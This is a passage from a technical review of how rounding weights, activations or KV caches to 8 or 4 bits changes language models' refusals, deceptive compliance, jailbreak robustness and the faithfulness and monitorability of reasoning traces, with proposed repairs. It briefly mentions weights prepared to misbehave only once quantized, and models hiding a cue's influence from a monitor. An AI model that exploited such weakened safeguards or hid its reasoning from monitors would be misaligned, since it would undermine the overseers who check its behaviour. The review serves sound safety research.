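| SORRY-Bench, harmful compliance | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| InFoBench, instructions followed | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| WildChat, successful replies | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |

At INT8, the model complied with 13 more requests to deceive and 4 fewer unsafe requests. If the two versions' results were independent, the 4.3-point rise in deceptive compliance would have a standard error of 4.1 points, and the fall in harmful compliance would have a standard error of 2.8 points, twice the size of the fall. Sampling error alone would often produce changes this large.

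A paired test could be more sensitive. If 31 of the 300 deception labels changed, 22 must have changed in one direction and 9 in the other, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.03. If 61 changed, the split was 37 to 24 and the p-value is about 0.12. Even a p-value of 0.03 would be weak evidence, because this was the largest of ten INT8 changes that Agnihotri and colleagues measured in this model.

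The INT4 results are clearer. Deceptive compliance rose by 11.0 points, or 2.7 standard errors. Harmful compliance rose by 4.3 points, which could be noise on its own, but a second measurement supports it. On 426 SORRY-Bench prompts, scored with that benchmark's own judge, the rate rose from 35.9% in BF16 to 44.1% at INT4. The two judges give very different rates even for the BF16 model, so only rates from the same judge can be compared.

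Agnihotri and colleagues call this pattern, in which some abilities and safeguards survive quantization better than others, "jagged robustness". They suggest that deception suffers more because its prompts are subtler. Their evidence for unevenness comes from the 4-bit versions, since all four INT8 changes in the table are about one standard error or less.

They also ran Qwen3-1.7B on 450 SORRY-Bench prompts. Harmful compliance was 56.7% in BF16, 59.8% at INT8 and 77.6% at INT4. They counted a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. By this measure, 3.1% of replies (14) were incoherent in BF16, 3.8% (17) at INT8 and 42% at INT4.

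These figures make the INT4 rise in harmful compliance hard to interpret. The judge counted 349 INT4 replies as compliant, but only 261 replies were coherent, so at least 88 of the "compliant" ones were repetitive text. The total rise from BF16 was 94 replies. Much of this rise may therefore reflect incoherent output, which is a serious fault but a different one from helping with harmful requests.

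### Other tests of refusal at eight bits

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) preregistered the main tests and used the 8-bit versions as a check on noise. Kaya gave three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights 562 harmful requests, with the first words of a compliant reply already filled in. Starting the reply this way makes refusal fragile, so any damage from rounding should be easier to see.

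With 8-bit weights, harmful replies became 0.7 percentage points more common in Qwen2.5-3B and 1.2 points less common in both Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. All three confidence intervals include zero. The judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the requests, respectively, but changes to "harmful" and changes away from it nearly cancelled out. One prompt that the original model refuses but the 8-bit version answers is therefore poor evidence that quantization weakened the model's safeguards.

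Kaya also let the models begin their own replies to 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past the model's training. The 8-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied 1.3 points less often than the original. The confidence interval was −3.8 to +1.0, so a large increase in compliance is unlikely for this model and test.

Abbas and colleagues found that LLM.int8() lowered harmful compliance by an estimated 1.0 point across eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights, after adjustment to human labels. Only SmolLM2-1.7B showed a significant individual change, and it refused more. The models also refused 19.6% of harmless prompts at 8 bits, compared with 18.6% in FP16, though no individual model's change was significant. Abbas and colleagues also cite work by Twagirayezu and Mitra on clinical benchmarks, where 8-bit GPTQ preserved safety and the effects of 4-bit versions depended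 on the model and task.

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) compared BF16 with LLM.int8() and the 4-bit NF4 format in six models. The table shows the share of replies to 313 harmful prompts that an automatic grader, StrongREJECT, scored above its threshold for harm.

| Model | BF16 | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.4% | 20.1% | 18.8% |
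| Qwen3-4B | 4.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 34.5% | 37.4% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusals removed | 90.4% | 89.8% | 87.5% |

The INT8 changes average very close to zero. The high rate for the model with extra safety training probably reflects grader errors more than the model's behaviour. That model tends to state that a request is illegal and then offer a safe alternative. Prosvirnin and colleagues think the grader mistakes these long replies for harmful instructions.

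They also looked for damage that the replies might not yet reveal. Just before the model began its reply, they used a method called the Jacobian lens to estimate which words its activations were making available for later output. They took the top 100 words at each layer, counted those on a fixed list about refusal, risk and illegality, and added the counts over all layers. With T as the total for a prompt, their measure is

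A = P(T for a random harmful prompt > T for a random harmless prompt)

The harmless prompts also contained alarming words, so vocabulary alone could not separate them from the harmful ones. An A of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. In BF16, A was about 0.97 in four of the six models, 0.895 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.593 in the model whose refusals had been removed. INT8 changed A by 0.001 in five models and by 0.011 in the sixth.

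NF4 lowered A by 0.041 in Qwen3-1.7B. In several Qwen models, it also shifted the activations on harmful prompts towards words that express compliance. Prosvirnin and colleagues call this the main vulnerability of quantized models, but harmful replies did not become more common at 4 bits in any of the six models. The shift might still matter under stronger attacks, which they did not test.

### Rounded activations and other languages

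Al Hakim and colleagues compared three formats that round activations as well as weights (FP8, LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant) with two 4-bit weight formats (GPTQ and AWQ). They tested the chat versions of Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts, a fine-tuned classifier found the same rate of harmful replies in FP8 as at full precision for Gemma (9.3%) and Llama (9.7%), while Qwen's rate fell from 12.7% to 12.3%. On the 939 prompts of Do-Not-Answer, the rate rose in FP8 from 5.4% to 7.7% for Gemma, from 6.1% to 6.5% for Llama and from 3.2% to 3.5% for Qwen. Gemma's rate rose by 2.2 to 2.9 points in each of FP8, LLM.int8() and both 4-bit formats. Quantization may have slightly weakened Gemma's refusals, or its full-precision score, the baseline for all four comparisons, may have been low by chance.

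Gemma quantized with SmoothQuant produced only invalid or irrelevant text, but the classifiers for HEx-PHI and Do-Not-Answer labelled 100% of it as harmful. Al Hakim and colleagues rightly excluded this combination from their analysis, but an automated safety report would have shown a total loss of refusals.

Refusal held up less well outside English. Al Hakim and colleagues ran MultiJail, which gives the same harmful instructions in several languages, three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The table shows the change in the share of safe replies, in percentage points, averaged over the three models and excluding the broken Gemma version.

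| Precision | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (eight versions) | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.5 |
| 4-bit (six versions) | −0.9 | −5.7 | −6.5 |

The largest 8-bit loss was in Llama with SmoothQuant, where safe replies in Arabic fell from 31.9% to 26.5%. Some of the replies no longer counted as safe may have been invalid rather than harmful, because the judge could also label a reply invalid. Llama was already weak in Arabic and Korean at full precision, with only 15.2% safe replies in Korean, so rounding accounted for only a small part of the problem.

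### Why four-bit results disagree

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the most alarming figures. Kadadekar tested six models with up to about 7 billion weights, in the GGUF formats that llama.cpp uses and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. Gemma 3 12B was the main judge. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 items, and its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9% of them.

The 8-bit format Q8_0 changed the judged refusal rate by at most 2.6 points. This covers only four of the six models, because Q8_0 itself seems to have been the baseline for the other two. Kadadekar looked for versions whose text quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline, or improved, while refusals fell by at least 10 points. None of the Q8_0 versions met these criteria, but 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions did, with refusals falling by 12 to 68 points. Using Claude's labels did not overturn any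 of these cases.

In the worst case, Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ, refusals fell by 68.2 points while a measure of text quality rose by 8.5. Rounding weights to 4 bits should not improve text quality that much, so another difference between the two runs, such as the software or the prompt template, may have contributed to both changes.

By contrast, the 4-bit format Q4_K_M changed judged refusals by at most 2.7 points. Kaya also found no shift with Q4_K_M in Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B. With the default 4-bit format of another program, MLX, Qwen2.5-3B continued a compliant opening into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. In the same format, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. The number of bits alone therefore does not predict how quantization affects refusal.

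Individual 4-bit versions can also be defective. Kaya excluded a GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B that had failed outright. In Al Hakim's tests, GPTQ lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, from 76.5% to 34.7%. However, the model's rate of harmful replies on Do-Not-Answer rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%.

In at least one case, human judges found that 4-bit quantization barely changed the safety of a model's replies. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five linguists label replies to 1,067 difficult questions. The linguists rated 90.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies as safe at full precision and 90.8% with a 4-bit method called QUIK. With a 2-bit method, they rated 78.8% as safe, and replies containing gibberish or repeated text rose from 0.7% to 6.3%.

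Kharinaev and colleagues also used Gemma 2 27B as a judge, which agreed with the linguists 92% of the time. Based on Gemma's labels, QUIK did not change Llama's safety rate, while AWQ lowered it by 3.6 points. In Mistral-7B, QUIK lowered the rate by 8.4 points and AWQ by 1.7. These tests covered only 4-bit and 2-bit quantization, so they give no direct evidence about INT8 or FP8.

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) varied precision and sampling temperature together. According to Abbas and colleagues, standard 4-bit quantization had little effect on safety in most models, and temperature had larger effects. An operator who tests a model's refusals at one temperature and serves it at another may therefore miss a larger change in safety than quantization causes.

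Abbas and colleagues' 4-bit results fall between these findings. Refusals, as counted by their corrected keyword detector, fell significantly in four of the eight small models, by up to 18.5 points, and rose significantly in none. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Increases and decreases largely offset each other across the eight models, so the pooled rate rose by only 0.5 points.

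All these studies concern ordinary rounding. A malicious publisher can also prepare open weights so that a model misbehaves only after someone quantizes it.

### Truthfulness and bias

In most tests of truthfulness and bias, a model chooses between given answers. On TruthfulQA, which includes common misconceptions among the options, Agnihotri and colleagues measured 51.5% accuracy for Qwen3-4B in BF16, 50.8% at INT8 and 51.9% at INT4. On BBQ, which tests for reliance on social stereotypes, accuracy was 42.0% in BF16, 43.7% at INT8 and 39.0% at INT4. Each test had 300 questions, so differences of this size are within sampling error.

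TruthfulQA scores may be a poor guide to a model's written answers. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 45.9% in BF16 to 46.8% at INT8 and 48.8% at INT4, although 42% of the INT4 model's replies on SORRY-Bench were incoherent.

With cloze scoring, Abbas and colleagues found no significant change on TruthfulQA in any of their eight models at 8 or 4 bits. With lettered scoring, 10 of 32 comparisons showed a significant change. However, the correct answer always came first in the original order, so much of this effect probably comes from shifts in which answer position the models prefer.

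Al Hakim and colleagues measured bias with several tests, including CrowS-Pairs, which uses pairs of sentences where one is more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, and the ideal is 50%. In FP8, the English score rose from 60.9% to 62.3% in Gemma, but fell from 65.1% to 64.8% in Llama and from 62.0% to 61.1% in Qwen.

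Al Hakim and colleagues' 8-bit results are too mixed to support their conclusion that quantization "consistently degrades fairness and safety". Qwen's combined fairness score improved with many of the methods, and Llama's 8-bit versions changed only slightly, in either direction, on most tests. The small drops in refusals in Korean and Arabic are better evidence of harm at 8 bits than any of the bias results.

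### Reasoning models with thinking switched on

Almost none of this evidence concerns models that reason at length before they reply. Prosvirnin and colleagues turned thinking off in every model that offered it. Kaya used a version of Qwen3-4B without a thinking mode and limited replies to 128 tokens. Abbas and colleagues limited replies to 64 tokens. Agnihotri and colleagues used Qwen3 models that can think, but do not mention thinking mode when they describe their set-up.

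Long reasoning could make a quantized model safer or less safe. It gives the model more chances to identify a request as harmful. But more tokens also means more places where rounding can change the reasoning, and the model might move from refusing to complying as it reasons.

Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, tested the safety of quantized L1 models with 1.5 and 8 billion weights, which accept an instruction to think for a given number of tokens. After extra safety training, the models answered 60 jailbreak prompts with thinking budgets of 512 to 3,600 tokens. GPTQ rounded the weights to INT8 or INT4 and left the activations at 16 bits. The models gave one reply per prompt, which Llama Guard 3 labelled.

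Longer thinking made replies safer at every precision. INT8 lowered the safety score by 3 to 7%, which Balaji and colleagues do not consider significant. With INT4 and a 512-token budget, the share of safe replies fell from 40% to 10% (24 replies to 6).

The INT4 loss is far too large to be sampling error, but the INT8 result is uncertain. If the 3 to 7% INT8 loss is in percentage points, it amounts to two to four of the 60 replies. With labels changing on 10% of prompts, a test of this size could reliably detect only losses of about 10 points or more. Detecting a loss of 3 points would take about 700 prompts.

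The longest thinking budget in this test was 3,600 tokens, much less than many reasoning models use on hard problems. Llama Guard, the judge in the test, had also supplied the reward during safety training, so the models may have learned to score well with Llama Guard in particular. This would affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between precisions, unless rounding disturbs this learned behaviour more than other behaviour.

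Balaji and colleagues argue that an INT8 model can make up for lost safety by using more thinking tokens in the same time. Their figures for the 1.5B model only partly support this. With 2,048 thinking tokens, the INT8 version came within 1.4% of the BF16 version's safety score at 1,024 tokens, but it took 19.1 seconds, compared with 14.9 for the BF16 version.

*ReasoningGuard* (2025) describes a safeguard that inserts safety reminders into a model's reasoning. The safeguard was "not sensitive to quantization configuration" in R1-Distill models with 8 billion and 32 billion weights. This suggests that such reminders can still work in quantized reasoning models, but it does not show whether quantization changes how often the models refuse without the reminders.

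No published study seems to have compared refusals in FP8 and BF16 versions of a large reasoning model with thinking switched on. Most of the 8-bit shifts in the smaller models above were close to zero, which gives some reason to expect little change. However, these results cannot rule out an effect that appears only over thousands of tokens.

### Whether traces stay faithful and readable

A reasoning trace is useful for oversight if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led to the answer, and monitorable, meaning that a person or program reading it can detect bad behaviour. Neither property seems to have been tested directly in 8-bit reasoning models.

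The closest evidence on faithfulness comes from ordinary chat models that explained their answers step by step. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tested six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights. In one test, the prompt included examples that biased the model towards a particular answer, and an explanation counted as unfaithful if it did not reflect that bias.

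LLM.int8() changed the share of faithful explanations in the four Qwen2.5 models by −2.4 to +1.2 points across three datasets. With 8-bit GPTQ, the changes ranged from −0.9 to +2.0 points. LLM.int8() lowered the share in Llama3-8B by 1.6 to 5.4 points.

Llama3-70B was an exception: it lost 8.8 to 10.6 points with LLM.int8() on all three datasets. The reported percentages are consistent with test sets of 350 to 500 items, and losses this large are unlikely to be due to chance on sets of that size. But none of the model's three 4-bit versions lost more than 3.6 points, so the cause is probably specific to this model's use with LLM.int8() rather than 8-bit precision in general.

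Wang and colleagues also asked 48 people to rate explanations from Qwen2.5 models. Ratings for coherence and trustworthiness were up to 8.5% lower for quantized models, counting both 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Language models used as judges did not reproduce the human ratings, so an automated check could miss such a decline.

Research on monitorability has looked at shorter traces instead of lower precision. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested models trained to reason more briefly and found that a monitor could detect sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear) almost as well when traces were up to 70% shorter. Heavy shortening reduced detection of other cognitive biases. When one version of Qwen3-8B trained to reason briefly gave the answer that a misleading cue pointed to, the monitor judged 40% of the time that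 the model had ignored the cue, compared with 6% for the original model. The shortened traces still mentioned the cue, but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached independently.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a similar loss of monitorability when GPT-OSS-120B learned to write shorter traces, and shows that further training can recover it. Eight-bit rounding barely changes the length of most models' traces, so it should cause little of this loss.

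Eight-bit rounding could change the wording of a model's reasoning. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* found the largest shifts at hesitation and branching words, though it found them in a model with 3-bit weights. Lotfi and colleagues caution that any disturbance to a model's weights or activations might have this effect where the next word is uncertain. If a model's mention of a misleading cue depends on such a point, rounding could remove the mention without changing the answer.

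Researchers could test whether quantization changes how often reasoning traces acknowledge a misleading cue. They would give the 8-bit and 16-bit versions the same questions with and without the cue. They would then count, for each version, how many traces acknowledge the cue when it changed the answer. They would also need repeated runs of the 16-bit model for comparison.

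## Why safety behaviour can fail while accuracy holds, and how it is repaired

Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and they do so by adjusting weights that already hold most of its other abilities. If that adjustment is small, rounding the weights might remove it and leave the older abilities mostly intact.

### Small changes to the weights

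Suppose safety training moves a weight by 0.002, and the weights that share its scale run from −0.2 to 0.2. The gap between neighbouring values in an N-bit integer format is

step = range / (2^N − 1)

which gives 0.4/255, or about 0.0016, in INT8 and 0.4/15, or about 0.027, in INT4. The change is larger than an INT8 step, so the rounded weight always moves by one or two steps. In INT4, only about 7.5% of weights lie close enough to a rounding boundary to move at all. The rest round to the value they would have had without safety training.

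The few INT4 weights that do move jump by 0.027, about 13 times too far. Averaged over many weights, these jumps roughly equal the original change, so INT4 does not erase it completely. It replaces a small shift in every weight with large shifts in a few, which adds a lot of noise.

Rounding to an 8-bit format can also erase the weight changes made by safety training. If the top of the range is 0.2 and training moved the weights by only 0.0002, about one in eight would round to a different value in INT8. In FP8 (E4M3), the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight, from about 0.0009 near 0.01 to 0.014 above 0.114, so even a change of 0.002 would usually disappear in the largest weights.

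The best evidence for this mechanism comes from unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private or copyrighted text. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied six unlearning methods to models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Four of the methods are also designed to preserve the model's other abilities. With those four, the models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average at full precision, but 83% after 4-bit quantization. At 8 bits, they behaved much as they did at full precision.

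Zhang and colleagues argue that the original and unlearned models become nearly identical at 4 bits because their weights were already so close. Unlearning typically uses a learning rate of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B. To remedy this, they raise the learning rate so that the weights move further, and update only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This reduces how much of that knowledge returns at 4 bits, but the results depend heavily on the exact settings.

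This explanation fits unlearning well because unlearning methods deliberately change the weights as little as possible. If safety training changed them as little, 4-bit rounding should remove most refusals from nearly every model. But Kaya and Kadadekar both found 4-bit versions that refused almost as often as the originals. Small weight changes may explain some losses at 4 bits, but not those that occur when only the KV cache is quantized.

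### Refusals with a quantized KV cache

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) rounded the keys and values of eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights and left the weights at 16 bits. Their five test sets contain 1,894 prompts, some of them harmless. In the main tests, the researchers rounded to integers with a separate scale for each token and used the classifier WildGuard to identify refusals. The table shows how often six of the models refused the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench.

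| Model | 16-bit cache | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 10.0% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 63.3% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 94.2% | 91.9% | 47.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 92.9% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 40.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 1.5% |

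Models lose refusals suddenly as precision falls, but the precision at which the losses begin varies by model. On a smaller set of prompts, Qwen2.5-7B had lost 5 of its 18 refusals at 6 bits, while Gemma 2 9B kept nearly all of its refusals down to 3 bits.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that perplexity, the usual check on a quantized model, does not reveal these losses. Their main example is Mistral-7B at 4 bits, which "loses 15.2% of its refusals" while its perplexity rises by only 3%. But their measure counts only changes from refusal to compliance. Going by the published rates, 50 requests changed in that direction and 44 in the other, so the net loss was six refusals, which could easily be due to chance.

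Qwen2.5-7B's collapse is far too large to be chance, but it also shows up in perplexity, which rose from 6.5 to about 1,800 at 6 bits and 45,000 at 4 bits. At 4 bits, WildGuard labelled 97% of the model's replies to harmless prompts as refusals, but only 10% of its replies to AdvBench's harmful prompts. A model that had lost only its safety training would answer harmless prompts normally, so this looks like a general breakdown. Most of the damage came from layer 0, where the key bias of Qwen2-family models is strongest.

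Yi-1.5-9B at 4 bits is a better example of a hidden loss. It lost 26 refusals and gained at most 8, a difference that would rarely arise by chance, while its perplexity rose only from 5.30 to 5.45. A model can therefore have a real loss of refusals with little change in perplexity, but the loss in the clearest case is much smaller than the headline figures.

### A change in wording that looks like a loss

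Some apparent losses come from how researchers detect refusals. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, tested shrinking the KV cache by deleting entries instead of rounding them. They placed each of 200 harmful requests after about 2,000 tokens of neutral text and deleted 70% of Qwen2.5-3B's cache before the model replied.

A search for standard refusal phrases found a refusal rate of 98.0% with the full cache and 80.5% with the reduced one, while a trained classifier found 99.0% and 99.5%. The two methods gave different results on 56 replies, and a human reader agreed with the classifier on 53 of them. The model was mostly still refusing, but in words that the keyword search missed.

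The classifier score also fell on a second set of harmful requests, from 97.0% to 92.5%, so deleting cache entries is not always harmless. Keyword errors cannot explain the results of Xu and colleagues either, because they used a classifier that agreed with human labels on 94% of 200 replies.

### The margin at eight bits

With an 8-bit integer cache, refusal rates on AdvBench changed by no more than 0.6 points in any of the eleven models. On HarmBench, a set of 320 harmful requests that the models refused less consistently, the changes ranged from −1.8 to +0.7 points. Across the eleven models, 60 HarmBench replies changed from refusal to compliance and 39 changed the other way, a net loss of 21 refusals in 3,520 replies. This may reflect a real drop of about 0.6 points, but the evidence is weak because all the models answered the same requests, so the changes are not independent.

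The size of the rounding steps gives a rough idea of the safety margin. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals began to fail at 6 bits, where the steps are about 4 times as large as at 8 bits. Gemma 2 9B's refusals began to fail at 2 bits, where the steps are 85 times as large as at 8 bits.

Qwen2.5-7B's ability to follow instructions tolerates less loss of cache precision than its ability to refuse, so accuracy probably failed before safety in this model. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact formatting rules, it passed 69.5% of prompts with a 16-bit cache, 59.9% at 8 bits and 31.1% at 7 bits. Part of the drop at 8 bits may be noise, since the 16-bit model passed only 64.0% when the researchers reran it in a different software environment.

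Safety behaviour has even less margin for error with an FP8 cache. Xu and colleagues served Qwen2.5-7B with vLLM and gave it 100 AdvBench requests. It refused 99 with a 16-bit cache, 93 with an E4M3 cache and 69 with the less precise E5M2. The drop with E5M2 is too large to be chance, though the drop with E4M3 could be. A likely cause is the key bias, which also made this model's MATH-500 score collapse with an FP8 cache.

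### Whether safety occupies a fragile subspace

Xu and colleagues propose a geometric reason why rounding could damage refusals before other behaviour. A model's activations at each layer are a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier research found that refusal depends on only a few directions in that space, which together define a subspace. Perplexity depends on the whole space, so it may barely change when a few directions become noisy.

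Their argument compares the strength of the signal with that of the rounding noise. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, then

SNR(safety) = α · SNR(whole space)

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. The factor α is the average squared activation per dimension in the safety subspace, divided by the average for the whole space. With α at 0.01, the safety signal would be 100 times more vulnerable to noise.

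The paper's claim that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable depends on an assumption that α lies between 0.001 and 0.01. The derivation does not establish that range, though the paper notes that such values would fit the observed losses. The proof also shows that a subspace with few dimensions is fragile only if its signal is weaker than average, and the main evidence for a weaker signal is the pattern the proof is meant to explain.

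A second result, which the paper calls a bound, concerns outliers. Rounding to evenly spaced values gives an average squared error of step²/12. With a shared scale, the widest channel's range, R, sets the step. With separate scales, each channel c has a step set by its own range, R_c. Separate scales therefore reduce the squared error in the safety-related channels by the fraction

1 − (average of R_c²) / R²

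If the widest channel has a range of 100 and the safety channels have ranges of 10, separate scales remove 99% of the safety channels' error. If the safety channels have ranges of 90, separate scales remove only 19%. The number of bits cancels out of the formula, so the formula can help to choose between scaling methods but not to determine whether 8 bits are enough.

To apply this idea, Xu and colleagues quantized one layer at a time and compared a shared scale with separate ones. At the most sensitive layer, separate scales prevented all the refusal losses in Gemma 2 9B but only 54.5% of them in Qwen2.5-7B. Rotating the keys and values before rounding them to 2 bits helped Gemma and hurt Qwen, as the researchers' theory predicted. Llama-3.1-8B fit the theory less well, because separate scales prevented 70% of its losses at one layer, but a finer scale across the whole model increased the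 losses in one test.

These experiments show that the placement of outliers affects how a model fails. They are weaker evidence for a special safety subspace, because reducing rounding error should protect other abilities too. A stronger test would add equal amounts of noise inside and outside the proposed subspace and measure both refusals and ordinary accuracy.

### Noise in general

Safety training might also leave refusals close to a decision boundary, which would make them fragile. If a model refuses when some internal score is above a threshold, the chance that rounding turns a refusal into compliance is Φ(−m/σ), the same formula that predicts flips in reward models. The score's distance above the threshold is m, and the typical size of the rounding noise is σ. Removing one bit roughly doubles σ. If m were 6 times σ at 8 bits, the chance of a flip would be about 0.1% at 7 bits, 7% at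 6 bits and 23% at 5 bits. Refusals could therefore start to fail suddenly even though the rounding error grows steadily.

However, the formula cannot give a flip rate above 50%, because unbiased noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90% of its refusals at 4 bits, and Gemma 2 9B lost 92% at 2 bits. Such large losses must involve a consistent shift towards compliance, or a general breakdown that the classifier counts as compliance.

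In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared quantization with random noise in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They gave the model harmful requests from HarmBench and counted harmful replies with the benchmark's own classifier, with Llama Guard 3, and by checking whether the reply lacked a standard refusal opening. They measured general accuracy as the average over 11 ordinary tests.

| Disturbance | General accuracy | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal opening |
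|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weakest weight noise | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Strongest activation noise | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

Every disturbance made harmful replies more common, so quantization is not the only one that weakens refusals. But in this model, rounding the weights harmed safety more than random noise that had a similar effect on general accuracy. Rounding to 4 bits increased harmful replies by about 10 points on each measure, while the weakest weight noise increased them by 3 to 4 points and lowered general accuracy slightly more.

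The results under stronger disturbances are harder to interpret because general accuracy fell by 12 to 16 points and, with the strongest activation noise, the two classifiers differed by 39 points on the same model's replies. Some of those replies may have been too garbled for the classifiers to judge reliably. The study did not test 8-bit quantization.

### Adding a safety term to quantization

Many quantization methods adjust a model so that rounding changes its outputs as little as possible. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) also aim to keep the rounded model from drifting back towards the base model that existed before chat and safety training.

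Their method runs ordinary sample text through the base model, the finished chat model and the quantized model. At each position, it selects the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely, and the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the chat model and the base model. It then minimizes

L = KL(chat ‖ quantized) − α · KL(base ‖ quantized)

where KL is the KL divergence. The first term uses the likely tokens and pulls the quantized model towards the chat model. The second uses the tokens on which the two references differ, and pushes the quantized model away from the base model. The weight α is 0.75. The method does not train the model's weights directly. It learns scalings and rotations, like those that other methods use against outliers, and merges them into the weights before rounding.

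Wee and colleagues tested the method with 4-bit weights and activations. The table gives accuracy on SafetyBench's multiple-choice questions. Their method builds on OSTQuant by adding the contrastive term.

| Model | Base, 16-bit | Chat, 16-bit | Chat, OSTQuant | Chat, contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3% | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
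| Qwen2-7B | 61.9% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

The contrastive loss recovered about half of the SafetyBench score that OSTQuant lost on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.3 points on Qwen2-7B. Using it takes 26 minutes on one A100 GPU for Llama-2-7B, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, and does not slow the finished model. The sample text comes from Wikipedia, so no one has to collect harmful prompts. But Al Hakim's tests of the 4-bit Llama showed that SafetyBench scores are weak evidence about refusals.

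### Patching the model afterwards

*Q-resafe* (2025) describes a repair for already quantized models. According to Al Hakim and colleagues, it uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other, so it can teach a model to favour a refusal over a harmful reply.

A patch can repair a quantized model without quantizing it again. Wee and colleagues object that *Q-resafe* needs extra curated data and works only when the weights alone are quantized, with some of them kept at higher precision. That would rule out the speed gain from 8-bit arithmetic on both weights and activations. They propose a competing method, but any patch of this kind does require preparing preference data.

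### Realigning the model during quantization

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to repair damage from another source. Fine-tuning a chat model on new data can weaken its refusals, especially if the data include harmful examples. Their method tries to restore the refusals while converting the fine-tuned model to 8-bit weights and activations, in three steps:

1. At each layer of the original, safe model, they train a simple linear classifier to separate the activations for harmful prompts from those for harmless ones. This takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor for a model with 7 billion weights.
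2. They run both kinds of prompt through the fine-tuned model while adjusting two sets of quantization settings, the smoothing factors and the limits at which large weights are clipped.
3. For harmless prompts, they choose settings that keep each layer's output close to its original value. For harmful prompts, they choose settings that move the activations further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, so that the model again treats the two kinds of prompt differently.

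The loss for one prompt at one layer is

L = (1 − y) · ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖² + y · λ · log(1 + e^(−(w·ĥ + b)))

where y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. W and h are the layer's weights and activations, and Ŵ and ĥ are their rounded versions. The classifier's boundary is set by w and b, and λ controls the strength of the safety term.

The table shows results for models fine-tuned on general instructions, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. The harmful score is measured on AdvBench requests, and accuracy on MMLU.

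| Model | Harmful score, fine-tuned | Harmful score, Q-realign at W8A8 | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, Q-realign at W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.2% | 8.7% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | 74.3% | 72.8% |
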